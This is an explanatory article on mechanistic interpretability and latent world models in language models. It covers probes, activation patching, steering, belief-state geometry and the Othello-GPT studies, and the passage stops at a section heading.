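# World models and multi-step circuits inside language models: what mechanistic interpretability has found

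## The dispute and the tools used to look inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output. Researchers record the numbers a network produces while it runs, look for patterns in them, and change some of them to see what effect that has. Much of this work concerns language models, which are networks trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It bears on an older dispute about what a model can learn from such training. Some hold that a model trained on text alone learns only which words tend to occur together. Others hold that prediction also pushes the model towards some record of whatever produced the text, such as the position on a chessboard when the text is a list of moves.

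Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, stated the sceptical view precisely. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent a speaker uses it to convey. Because intents concern things outside language, they argue that a system given only form cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives. Their illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two stranded English speakers and learns the statistics of their messages well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. When the other is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot send a useful reply because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

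Bender and Koller also answered the reply that a network's internal representations might themselves amount to meaning. They granted that such representations capture something, such as which words are similar, but called this a weak reflection of meaning. Their second concession, which may matter more, concerned a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub. They argued that it could not learn to execute a program, because the code comes without its outputs. But some of that code consists of unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and they accepted that a learner equipped to interpret those tests would have partial access to what the code does. Much other text resembles a unit test, since it records step by step what some process did.

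Chess transcripts are text of that kind, and they provided early evidence hinting at the other side's view. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from scratch on the moves of up to 200,000 games. Their notation lists only the starting and ending square of each move, so the model was never given the board position. They then gave it the first part of a new game and the starting square of the next move, and checked whether the ending square it predicted was legal. That depends on which piece is on the starting square and what blocks its way, both of which can be worked out from the earlier moves. The predicted square was legal 97.7% of the time after training on all 200,000 games, and 74.0% after training on 15,000.

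Bender and Koller could accept that a chess model has a flawless internal board and still keep their conclusion, because the model would have no communicative intents. Toshniwal and colleagues also tested their model only through prompts, so it may have produced legal moves by using a large stock of shortcuts. Later work on Othello-GPT, a model trained on another board game, looked for the board inside the model. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots do far better, but as Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, two systems can give the same answers by quite different means. Whether a model holds the state of the situation that a text describes, and uses it, depends on what happens between input and output.

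### One token's path through a transformer

Most language models today are transformers, which are built from a stack of similar layers. A forward pass is one run of the model from input to a prediction of the next token. As an example, we can follow the last token of the text "The lamp is on and the door is open. Ann walks up and", the second "and", through one forward pass.

The model first looks up a vector for the token in a table called the embedding matrix. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. At this point it contains nothing about lamps or doors. It is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has two blocks, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and both work by addition. Leaving out a rescaling step, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues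 (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update of the stream x in one layer as

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The residual stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and everything the blocks have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel in which what an early layer writes remains available to later layers unless some layer deletes it. Most of the tools below examine an activation, meaning the stream's vector at one layer and one position.

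Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block contains several heads, and each head weights the current position and all earlier ones by how well a "key" vector computed at each position matches a "query" vector computed at the current one. The head then takes a weighted sum of vectors computed from the streams at those positions, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the current stream. This is how information about "open" can reach the final "and". Because heads cannot draw on later positions, only the last position has access to the whole text. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes that this makes it a natural place to look for any computation that depends on the whole text.

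The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the stream's size. The MLP can combine information that attention has gathered, for instance using "door" and "open" to compute whether a person can walk in.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. To write longer text, the model appends a token and runs again.

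Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. This model predicts the next token from the current token alone, so the most it can learn is which tokens tend to follow which. For example, it can learn to score "Obama" highly after "Barack". Such a model uses only surface statistics, and the dispute is over what the layers add.

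### Features, directions and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found it hard to define the term more strictly. Defining a feature as "any function of the input" would include arbitrary mixtures of features, while "any property that humans understand" would exclude structure nobody has recognised yet. They provisionally defined features as properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

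Most of the tools depend on the assumption that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If two features have directions W₁ and W₂ and are present with strengths s₁ and s₂, the activation is s₁W₁ + s₂W₂. The directions need not line up with individual entries of the vector. If you rotated the whole residual stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically, so there is no reason to expect a single entry, such as entry 417, to mean anything by itself.

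A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A model that uses these can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then interfere with one another. For example, suppose five features share two dimensions, with their directions 72 degrees apart, and only one feature is active, at strength 1. Measured along each of the five directions, the activation is 1 for the active feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, although they are absent, and −0.81 for each of the other two. If the next layer subtracts 0.31 from every value and sets negative results to zero, only the active feature remains, at 0.69.

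When two features on either side of a third are both active, their sum points exactly at the third. After the same filtering, the output is 0.31 for the absent feature and zero for both active ones. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs and two are seldom active together. The pentagon is one of the arrangements that emerged when Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks on artificial data. They warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

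### Reading an activation

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that a researcher trains to predict a property from a model's activations, without changing the model. A linear probe that predicts whether a door is open takes a weighted sum of the activation h using weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a probability. The weights define a direction, and the probe measures how far the activation lies along it. A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. It can find properties that no single direction separates, but it can also do some of the computation that the researcher means to attribute to the model.

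Even a very accurate probe does not show that the model uses the property. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. According to an overview of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a probe for "cat" is also only as good as the range of cat contexts in its training examples, and a model may have separate directions for cats as pets and cats as a metaphor.

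The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in a 2020 blog post, needs no training. It applies the model's own final unembedding to the residual stream after a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. The result is a ranked list of tokens for that layer and position, and a researcher can watch the list change with depth. The method is only an approximation. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) caution in *PatchLens* that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear near the top of the list.

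One problem is that middle layers may not use the same directions as the last layer. The tuned lens corrects for this by applying a learned adjustment for each layer before the unembedding. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a newer variant, the J-lens, which instead uses the average Jacobian. This matrix gives the average effect of small changes at one layer on the values at the last layer.

### Changing an activation

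An intervention changes a model's activations during a forward pass. In activation patching, the replacement activations come from a run on another input. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs the second and notes that the model predicts "Rome". The researcher then runs the second prompt again, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the saved one from the first prompt. If the prediction changes to "Paris", that activation was sufficient, in this context, to carry the difference between the prompts. If nothing changes, the relevant information was elsewhere. Each location tested requires another forward pass, so testing 10 tokens at each of 32 layers takes 320 passes.

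Patching swaps the whole activation vector, while steering changes it only along one feature's direction, by adding or subtracting a multiple of that direction. Researchers often find the direction by averaging the activations for inputs with the property, subtracting the average for inputs without it, and dividing the difference by its length. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) uses this method.

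Ablation tests whether a model needs a component by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average. A single neuron usually contributes to many features, so removing one is an imprecise test. Researchers can instead remove a direction in the model's activations. In one version, which Millière and Buckner describe, researchers train a linear probe, delete the direction it found, train a fresh probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. If the model then does worse at its task, it was probably using the deleted information. Attribution graphs extend this kind of causal question to a whole chain of components.

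### A worked example in two dimensions

This example uses invented numbers and a model whose residual stream has only two dimensions. A researcher feeds the model four versions of the text about Ann, varying the door and the lamp, and records the activation at the final "and" after a middle layer.

| Door | Lamp | Activation | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | on | (11, −2) | 5 |
| open | off | (−5, 10) | 5 |
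| closed | on | (5, −10) | −5 |
| closed | off | (−11, 2) | −5 |

Neither entry alone separates open from closed. In the first column, the open cases have 11 and −5 and the closed ones have 5 and −11, so no threshold divides them, and the second column has the same problem. The average of the two open activations is (3, 4) and the average of the two closed ones is (−3, −4). Dividing their difference, (6, 8), by its length, 10, gives the door direction, (0.6, 0.8). The probe multiplies each entry of an activation by the matching entry of the door direction and adds the results. For the first row, this gives 0.6 × 11 + 0.8 × (−2) = 5. The probe gives 5 for both open doors and −5 for both closed ones, so it classifies all four cases correctly.

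Two models, A and B, could produce exactly these activations and differ only in their later layers. If the activation is (a, b), suppose the score for "enters" exceeds the score for "knocks" by 0.6a + 0.8b in model A and by 0.8a − 0.6b in model B. The coefficients in model B, (0.8, −0.6), give the direction of the lamp. With the lamp on and the door open, both models predict "enters", A by a margin of 5 and B by 10. The probe gives the same result for both models because it uses only the activations, which are identical.

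A steering edit can. To turn "open" into "closed", the researcher subtracts 10 times the door direction:

(11, −2) − 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (11, −2) − (6, 8) = (5, −10)

The text still describes an open door, but the activation now matches a closed door and a lit lamp. Model A's margin becomes 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × (−10) = −5, and its prediction switches to "knocks". Model B's margin is 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × (−10) = 10, the same as before. A probe can read the state of the door from both models, but only A uses it to choose the next word.

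The other tools can give misleading results with the same numbers. Suppose the researcher patches model B with the activation from the text in which the door is closed and the lamp is off. The margin falls from 10 to −10, and the researcher could easily attribute the drop to the door, although the lamp caused all of it. The two prompts in a patching experiment should therefore differ as little as possible. A nonlinear probe can mislead when it tests for the property "the door is open and the lamp on, or the door is closed and the lamp off". No straight line separates the rows that have this property from the rows that lack it, but the probe can still get all four right by multiplying the door score by the lamp score, even though neither model computes that product.

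Real models have streams with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and when features are in superposition, subtracting one direction disturbs others a little. A large enough edit can also push the activation to values that no ordinary text produces, so the output may change only because the model has stopped working properly. Millière and Buckner therefore ask that the output change in the way the hypothesis predicts, and in a way that mere disturbance would not explain. In model A, for example, an edit of the same length along the lamp direction turns (11, −2) into (3, 4) and leaves the margin at 5.

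## What would count as a latent world model

Models A and B in the worked example held the same information about the door, but only A used it. Whether B has a latent world model of the door depends on the definition, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that even "world model" lacks a precise one. Here, a latent world model means internal representations that correspond to the states and structure of a domain and that the model uses to produce its output. Four conditions make this definition testable.

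A language model trained on lists of moves around a ring of six rooms can illustrate the conditions for a latent world model. Every walk starts in the same room, each move is "left" or "right", and the text never names a room.

- Decodability: a simple probe can read the current room from the activations.
- Structure: relations among the representations mirror relations among the rooms. For example, a "right" move changes the representation of each room into that of its right-hand neighbour.
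- Use: later layers draw on the representation to predict the next token.
- Equivalence: the model treats "right, right, left" like "right", because both lead to the same room.

A probe may be able to read the current room from a model's activations even when the model lacks other properties of a world model. For example, the model might memorise an arbitrary code for the room at the end of each familiar list of moves. A probe could read the codes, but the model would have no way of getting from one room's code to the next. Or the model might represent two routes to the same room with different activations. A probe could read the room correctly from both, while the model's later layers still respond to the difference.

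Philosophers discuss the combination of structure and use under the term "exploitable isomorphism", from Nicholas Shea (2014). An isomorphism is a one-to-one mapping that preserves relations. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) cites Shea and a 2026 article by Williams for two conditions on representing a world, structural isomorphism and exploitation. Isomorphism alone is easy to find, because anyone can pair six distinct activations with the six rooms and then pick out some relation among the activations that matches "next door to". Exploitation requires the model's own computation to depend on that relation, so it can't be chosen freely.

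Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe two conditions that the philosophers Williams and Yetman set for representation in language models. A feature represents something only if it plays a causal role in the model's robust behaviour concerning that thing, and the model uses it in a way that explains success at the task. The second condition rules out cases where an edit changes the output merely by damaging the model. Beckmann and Queloz also explain that sceptics want more than correlation because any model that predicts the output of a complex process well will have some internal variables that correlate with the variables of that process.

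### A formal version

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, turn most of this into equations. They cut the network in two at a middle layer. The function f₁ turns the input into activations and f₂ turns the activations into the output. The world w reaches the network only through an observation function α, which in the ring example writes down the moves. The activations contain a world model M if

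g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w)

where φ₁ reduces the world to the simplified state of interest (the room) and g is the probe. Both functions must come from a class of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance. Without that restriction every network would pass, since one could choose any g at all and declare its output to be the model. In practice the equation holds only approximately, and Li and colleagues accept that a network may combine a partial world model with miscellaneous heuristics.

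They add further conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function reads M straight from the input. This excludes more than one might expect. Tables of how often words occur together already contain a rough linear model of relations such as country and capital, so a network that receives such tables has not learned the relation merely because a probe finds it there. A world model is "emergent" if no simple function reads M from the output. A network trained to report the sentiment of a review will obviously represent sentiment. (The word has nothing to do here with abilities that appear suddenly in training.)

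Li and colleagues say a network uses M only if M predicts some aspect of the output, even when someone changes the activations. Their example is a 2017 network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The neuron therefore has a causal effect on the output, but it is far from a complete model because sentiment alone does not determine the next character. Li and colleagues expect complete causal models only in synthetic tasks. They speculate that in general-purpose systems we can hope for at most a "local" world model, which holds for a limited range of inputs.

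Part of equivalence follows from the equation. If two routes end in the same room, φ₁ gives them the same value, so the probe must as well. The outputs can still differ, because f₂ may also read parts of the activation that g ignores. Beckmann and colleagues report such a case in a model of taxi routes, where two routes decode to the same junction even when the model fails a test of whether it continues them in the same way. Structure is mostly missing from Li and colleagues' definition. They deliberately leave out the effects of actions, so six arbitrary codes for six rooms could satisfy it.

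### Why decoding is weak evidence

Even if a chess model's activations stored only the list of moves, a large enough probe could learn to replay the game and report the square of every piece. Hewitt and Liang (2019) state in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses no information about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. This also applies to networks with random weights, which scramble their input but usually preserve enough information to tell one input from another. Many probing studies, including those on Othello, therefore use an untrained network as a baseline.

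Hewitt and Liang proposed a further check, the control task. In their main example, a probe uses the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model, to tag each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. "Run" might always get tag 17, whether it is a noun or a verb. No linguistic rule predicts these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

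| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it can memorise random tags almost as well as it can learn parts of speech, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Probes on ELMo's first layer were 0.6 points more accurate on part of speech than those on its second, but the linear probe was 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead may come from probes using a word's identity to predict its tag.

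A control task catches only the shortcut it imitates. Memorising words is a natural shortcut in tagging but much less so in other tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for instance, had to guard against probes that only detect how far along a chain of thought an activation lies, so it gives all activations at one position the same random label. A probe's success on a control task may also depend partly on the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a representation cannot itself help with random labels.

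Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea of limiting the probe's power. If probing measures how much information a representation carries about a property, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, and there is no difference between "finding" the property and "learning the task". They also prove, on the mild assumption that no two words in context get identical vectors, that a network's activations for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. The proof does not depend on anything specific to language, so it also implies that a network's activations for a list of chess moves contain exactly as much information about the board as the moves themselves.

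Pimentel and colleagues are right about information, but a latent world model also needs that information in a form the model can readily use. Every attention and MLP block begins by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so if a property lies along one direction, the next block can pick it up in a single step. The model would still have to compute a property that takes a large network to extract. This is a reason, independent of selectivity, to prefer simple probes.

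### Hard cases

Good predictions alone do not establish a world model either. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly by looking up the moves so far in a table. There are 15,120 possible sequences of five moves but only 1,260 resulting positions, so the table lists each of these positions twelve times. Because it gives the same answer each time, it satisfies equivalence to an outside observer. But the twelve entries share nothing except that answer, and a probe given only an entry's number would have to compute the board itself. Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that converses by looking up memorised replies, is the language version of this table. Beckmann and Queloz describe the deflationary view as treating language models as real-world approximations of Blockhead.

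A powerful probe can decode the state from a random network, but the network's predictions are worthless, so there are no successful predictions for the representation to explain. Li and colleagues suggest testing this directly by replacing f₁ with a random function and training the same kind of probe on its output. If the new probe also recovers M, the trained layers have not done anything that matters for M.

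The hardest case is a correct map that the rest of the model does not use. Li and colleagues imagine activations in two parts, where one part contains the world model and f₂ reads only the other. The map may be decodable, match the domain exactly and represent equivalent routes the same way, but it still fails the criterion of use, as the door did in model B. Only an intervention can reveal this, and a null result is hard to interpret because later layers may use the map on inputs that the researcher did not try.

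A world state also differs from a stored fact. "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" is true whatever text the model is processing, so the weights can store it once. The room at the end of "right, right, left" depends on the text, so the model has to compute it during the forward pass. The distinction is not sharp, because stored facts can also have structure, as the locations of cities do.

In reinforcement learning, "world model" usually has a more ambitious meaning. *World Models* (2018) describes a large network that learns a compressed representation of an environment, and a small controller that then learns to perform a task using it. The designers decide where that model sits and what it is for, whereas a latent world model has no designated place and need not simulate the results of actions not taken. For example, a latent model of a ring of rooms could represent the current room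 perfectly without ever comparing two routes to a goal.

### Prediction and beliefs about hidden states

Training scores a language model only on how well it predicts the next token, so it is not obvious why the model should represent a state. One answer comes from computational mechanics, a theory of what an optimal predictor must retain from the past. For example, a machine might have two hidden states, A and B, and print one letter at each step. In state A it prints h with probability 0.8 and t with probability 0.2, and in state B these probabilities are reversed. After each letter, it switches state with probability 0.1. An observer who sees only the letters can assign a probability to each hidden state, and this pair of probabilities is called the belief state.

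The observer starts at 0.5 for each state and sees an h. The probability of being in A and printing h was 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and for B it was 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Dividing 0.4 by the total, 0.5, gives 0.8 for A. The machine may since have switched, so the probability that it is now in A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The probability that the next letter is h is then 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write both steps of the update as

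η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where η is the old belief as a row of probabilities, T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of printing x while moving from one state to another, and **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. Repeating the update gives these values:

| Letters so far | Probability of A | Probability that h comes next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
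| h | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| h, h | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| h, t | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| t, h | 0.57 | 0.54 |

A model that merely counted letters would make the same prediction after "h, t" as after "t, h", and would be wrong both times.

In this machine, the next-letter probability determines the belief, so a probe could not tell which of the two a model represents. Shai and colleagues describe a process in which the same probability can accompany different beliefs. It endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who joins midway and sees "0, 1" knows that a random digit comes next. After "1, 0" the next digit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but because the observer does not know which of the two digits was the random one. If a 0 comes next, the digit after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A predictor that had kept only the 50–50 forecast could not tell these cases apart.

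A recurrent network carries the past forward in a single running state, so it provably has to keep all such differences to predict optimally. A transformer can go back to earlier positions through attention, so Shai and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis for transformers and test it. They trained a small transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states. Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the beliefs that can arise form a fractal. A linear map from the 64-dimensional residual stream to the triangle reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle.

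A second process generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token forecast. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between forecasts poorly (R² = 0.31). The full geometry appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all layers. They did not intervene on the beliefs or look for a circuit that updates them. Someone has also built a transformer by hand that solves this task perfectly without a linear layout, so such a layout is not inevitable.

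In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined how a one-layer transformer computes the Mess3 beliefs. Exact updating goes token by token, but attention processes all earlier tokens in parallel. They found that attention adds a separate correction for each earlier token, and that the correction is smaller for tokens further back. For the machine above, their formula gives 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.192 = 0.932 after two h's, where the correct belief is 0.835. After three h's it gives 1.09, which is too large to be a probability. The activations after attention accordingly form a different fractal from the correct one, and the correct one appears only after the MLP.

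Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, later found evidence that transformers use the beliefs they represent. They trained transformers on sequences produced by two interacting agents and found the belief about each agent in its own subspace. For two agents with three states each and three possible actions, keeping the beliefs separate takes 10 dimensions instead of 26. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. The edit did not work for every process they tried.

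All of these models are tiny and were trained on data from the process being studied. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied six open models trained on ordinary text, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They prompted each with 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden-state processes, 30 of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of process, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did, so the probes recovered more than next-token predictions. When the researchers inserted a different belief at the last ten positions, the output shifted to match it, while a random belief had no such effect.

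These results are weaker than they look. Even when the probes for Qwen3.5-9B worked best, the model's predictions were typically only about as accurate as those of a rule using the last three to five letters. Inserting a belief also inserts a next-token forecast, because the belief determines the forecast, and that forecast may be what changed the output. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions. The linear layout also may not be general. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that a language model's beliefs about the mean and spread of a distribution lie on curved surfaces.

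For natural language, Shai and colleagues expect the full set of possible beliefs to need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model could hold them only in compressed form. Board games have the same problem of size but no uncertainty, because a complete list of moves in chess or Othello determines the position. The belief state is then the board position itself.

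## Board positions inside models trained on games

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A game record lists only the squares where the players put their discs. To work out whether the disc on D4 is black or white after 30 moves, you need to know its starting colour and every flip since then, and a single move can flip discs several squares away.

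In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked inside a model for the kind of board representation that Toshniwal and colleagues had inferred only from a chess model's behaviour. They trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with 8 layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream, to predict the next move in Othello games. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start, and nothing in the setup indicates which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 games between human players.

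On new games, the top prediction of the version trained on synthetic games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorizing whole games can't explain this, because Li and colleagues also trained a version without any game that opens on C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. Some positions from the missing games can also be reached from other openings, but the model was never trained on the missing games' move sequences.

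### Probing for black, white and empty

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The lowest error rates they found in any layer were:

| Network | Linear probe (%) | Nonlinear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The linear probes did little better than a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random. Such a probe would be wrong about 23.5% of the time, half the 47% error rate of a probe that always predicts "empty". Telling empty squares from occupied ones is easy, because a square is occupied if it appears in the list of moves or is one of the four in the centre. Only the nonlinear probes recovered the colours, which are harder to determine.

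The same kind of nonlinear probe had an error rate of about 25% on the untrained network, so the trained layers, rather than the probes, must have done most of the computation needed to determine the colours. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way, but later work revised this part of their account.

### Changing one disc

To test whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues edited it. Suppose they want E6 to change from white to black. They keep the probe fixed, compute how far its output is from the desired board, and move the activation a small step in the direction that reduces this difference fastest:

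x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x is the activation, L is the probe's loss measured against the desired board, and α sets the step size. They repeated this step until the probe classified E6 as black. Editing after only one layer is not enough, because later layers still use information that the edit left unchanged. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's original colour. They therefore edited the activation at the last position after layer 4, let the model compute one more layer, edited again, and continued through the final layer.

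Li and colleagues tested whether the predicted moves fit the new board. For an edited board with N legal moves, they took the model's N highest-ranked moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that were missing. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so it counts as two errors. The average over 1,000 cases was 0.12 errors, which means the list contained exactly the legal moves in at least 94% of cases. The model's predictions without the edit averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the edited board.

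Another 1,000 cases used edited boards that no legal game could produce. The model averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. This is the strongest result in the paper because training contained no game that reached these boards, so the model can't have memorised which moves follow them. Merely damaging the activations also wouldn't produce the right legal moves for an impossible position.

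The same edit can show which squares matter for a prediction. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the top move fell. In the model trained on synthetic games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the model trained on championship games, as one would expect when the players were trying to win.

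### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the same model linearly encodes whether each square belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. They trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine" (the current player's colour), "yours" or "empty". These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for a linear probe on colours and 98.7% for a nonlinear one.

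A single square illustrates why a linear probe for colour fails. Suppose a direction for D4 has the value +1 when the disc there is mine and −1 when it is yours. If the disc stays black for two moves, the value is +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A white disc gives the opposite values. Both colours therefore produce both values over a game, and no threshold separates them. A black disc is either "mine on Black's turn" or "yours on White's turn", the same kind of combination that a straight line could not separate in the door and lamp example. A nonlinear probe can combine the disc's value with whose turn it is, which is probably what Li and colleagues' probes did.

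The relative code also suits the task because the legal moves would stay the same if every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other player. A model that represents discs as "mine" and "yours" can therefore use the same later computations for both players. If it represented colours instead, it would need two sets of computations or an extra step.

With linear directions, the edit is a single addition at each layer. To turn one of the opponent's discs into one's own, Nanda and colleagues add a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream. This gave 0.10 errors on average, about the same as the gradient method's 0.12. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which gave 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method. Without an edit, there were about 2.7 errors in both tests.

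A failed probe therefore shows only that the model does not represent the researcher's chosen property in a form that the probe can read. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call this a nonlinear code, but gravity depends on the square of the distance, so the square may be the natural quantity for a model of gravity. However, a researcher who tries enough properties may find one that a probe can predict by accident. This is less of a concern in Othello because the game's symmetry gives an independent reason to expect the model to encode pieces relative to the current player, and editing that encoding changes the model's predicted moves as expected.

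### Seven more models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on the same games. After training on the full synthetic set, each model's top prediction was an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2%. Pretraining on ordinary text did not consistently help. GPT-2 made errors on 13.6% of championship positions with pretraining and 5.6% without it.

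The paper also claims "up to 99% accuracy" in what it calls unsupervised grounding, and presents this as stronger evidence than probes can give. Yuan and Søgaard use the term for matching one model's activations with another's, not with the squares of a real board. They fit a linear map from the activations of, say, GPT-2 to those of Mistral, and measure the cosine similarity between the mapped activations and the real ones. In the supervised version, they fit the map on pairs of activations from the same point in the same game. In the unsupervised version, they have no pairs, so they train the map against a second network that learns to distinguish mapped activations from real ones, and then refine it. The unsupervised similarities they report range from 72.6% to 97.2%.

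Two models could reach high similarity because both represent the board, or because both represent the latest move or how far the game has gone. The first explanation is less likely here because the models had trained on only 20,000 games. With that much synthetic data, their top predictions were illegal between 27% and 38% of the time, so they can hardly have shared an accurate representation of the board. Oddly, on synthetic games BART and Mistral scored 97.2% without matched pairs and only 79.1% with them.

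Yuan and Søgaard also found that, in the games they illustrate, the square whose embedding is closest to that of the predicted move is a neighbouring square. This suggests that the models learn something about the board's fixed layout, but it does not show that they track where the discs are at a given moment. The study extends the finding about legal moves to larger models and other architectures, but the probes and edits remain the better evidence about the board itself.

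### One algorithm or many local rules

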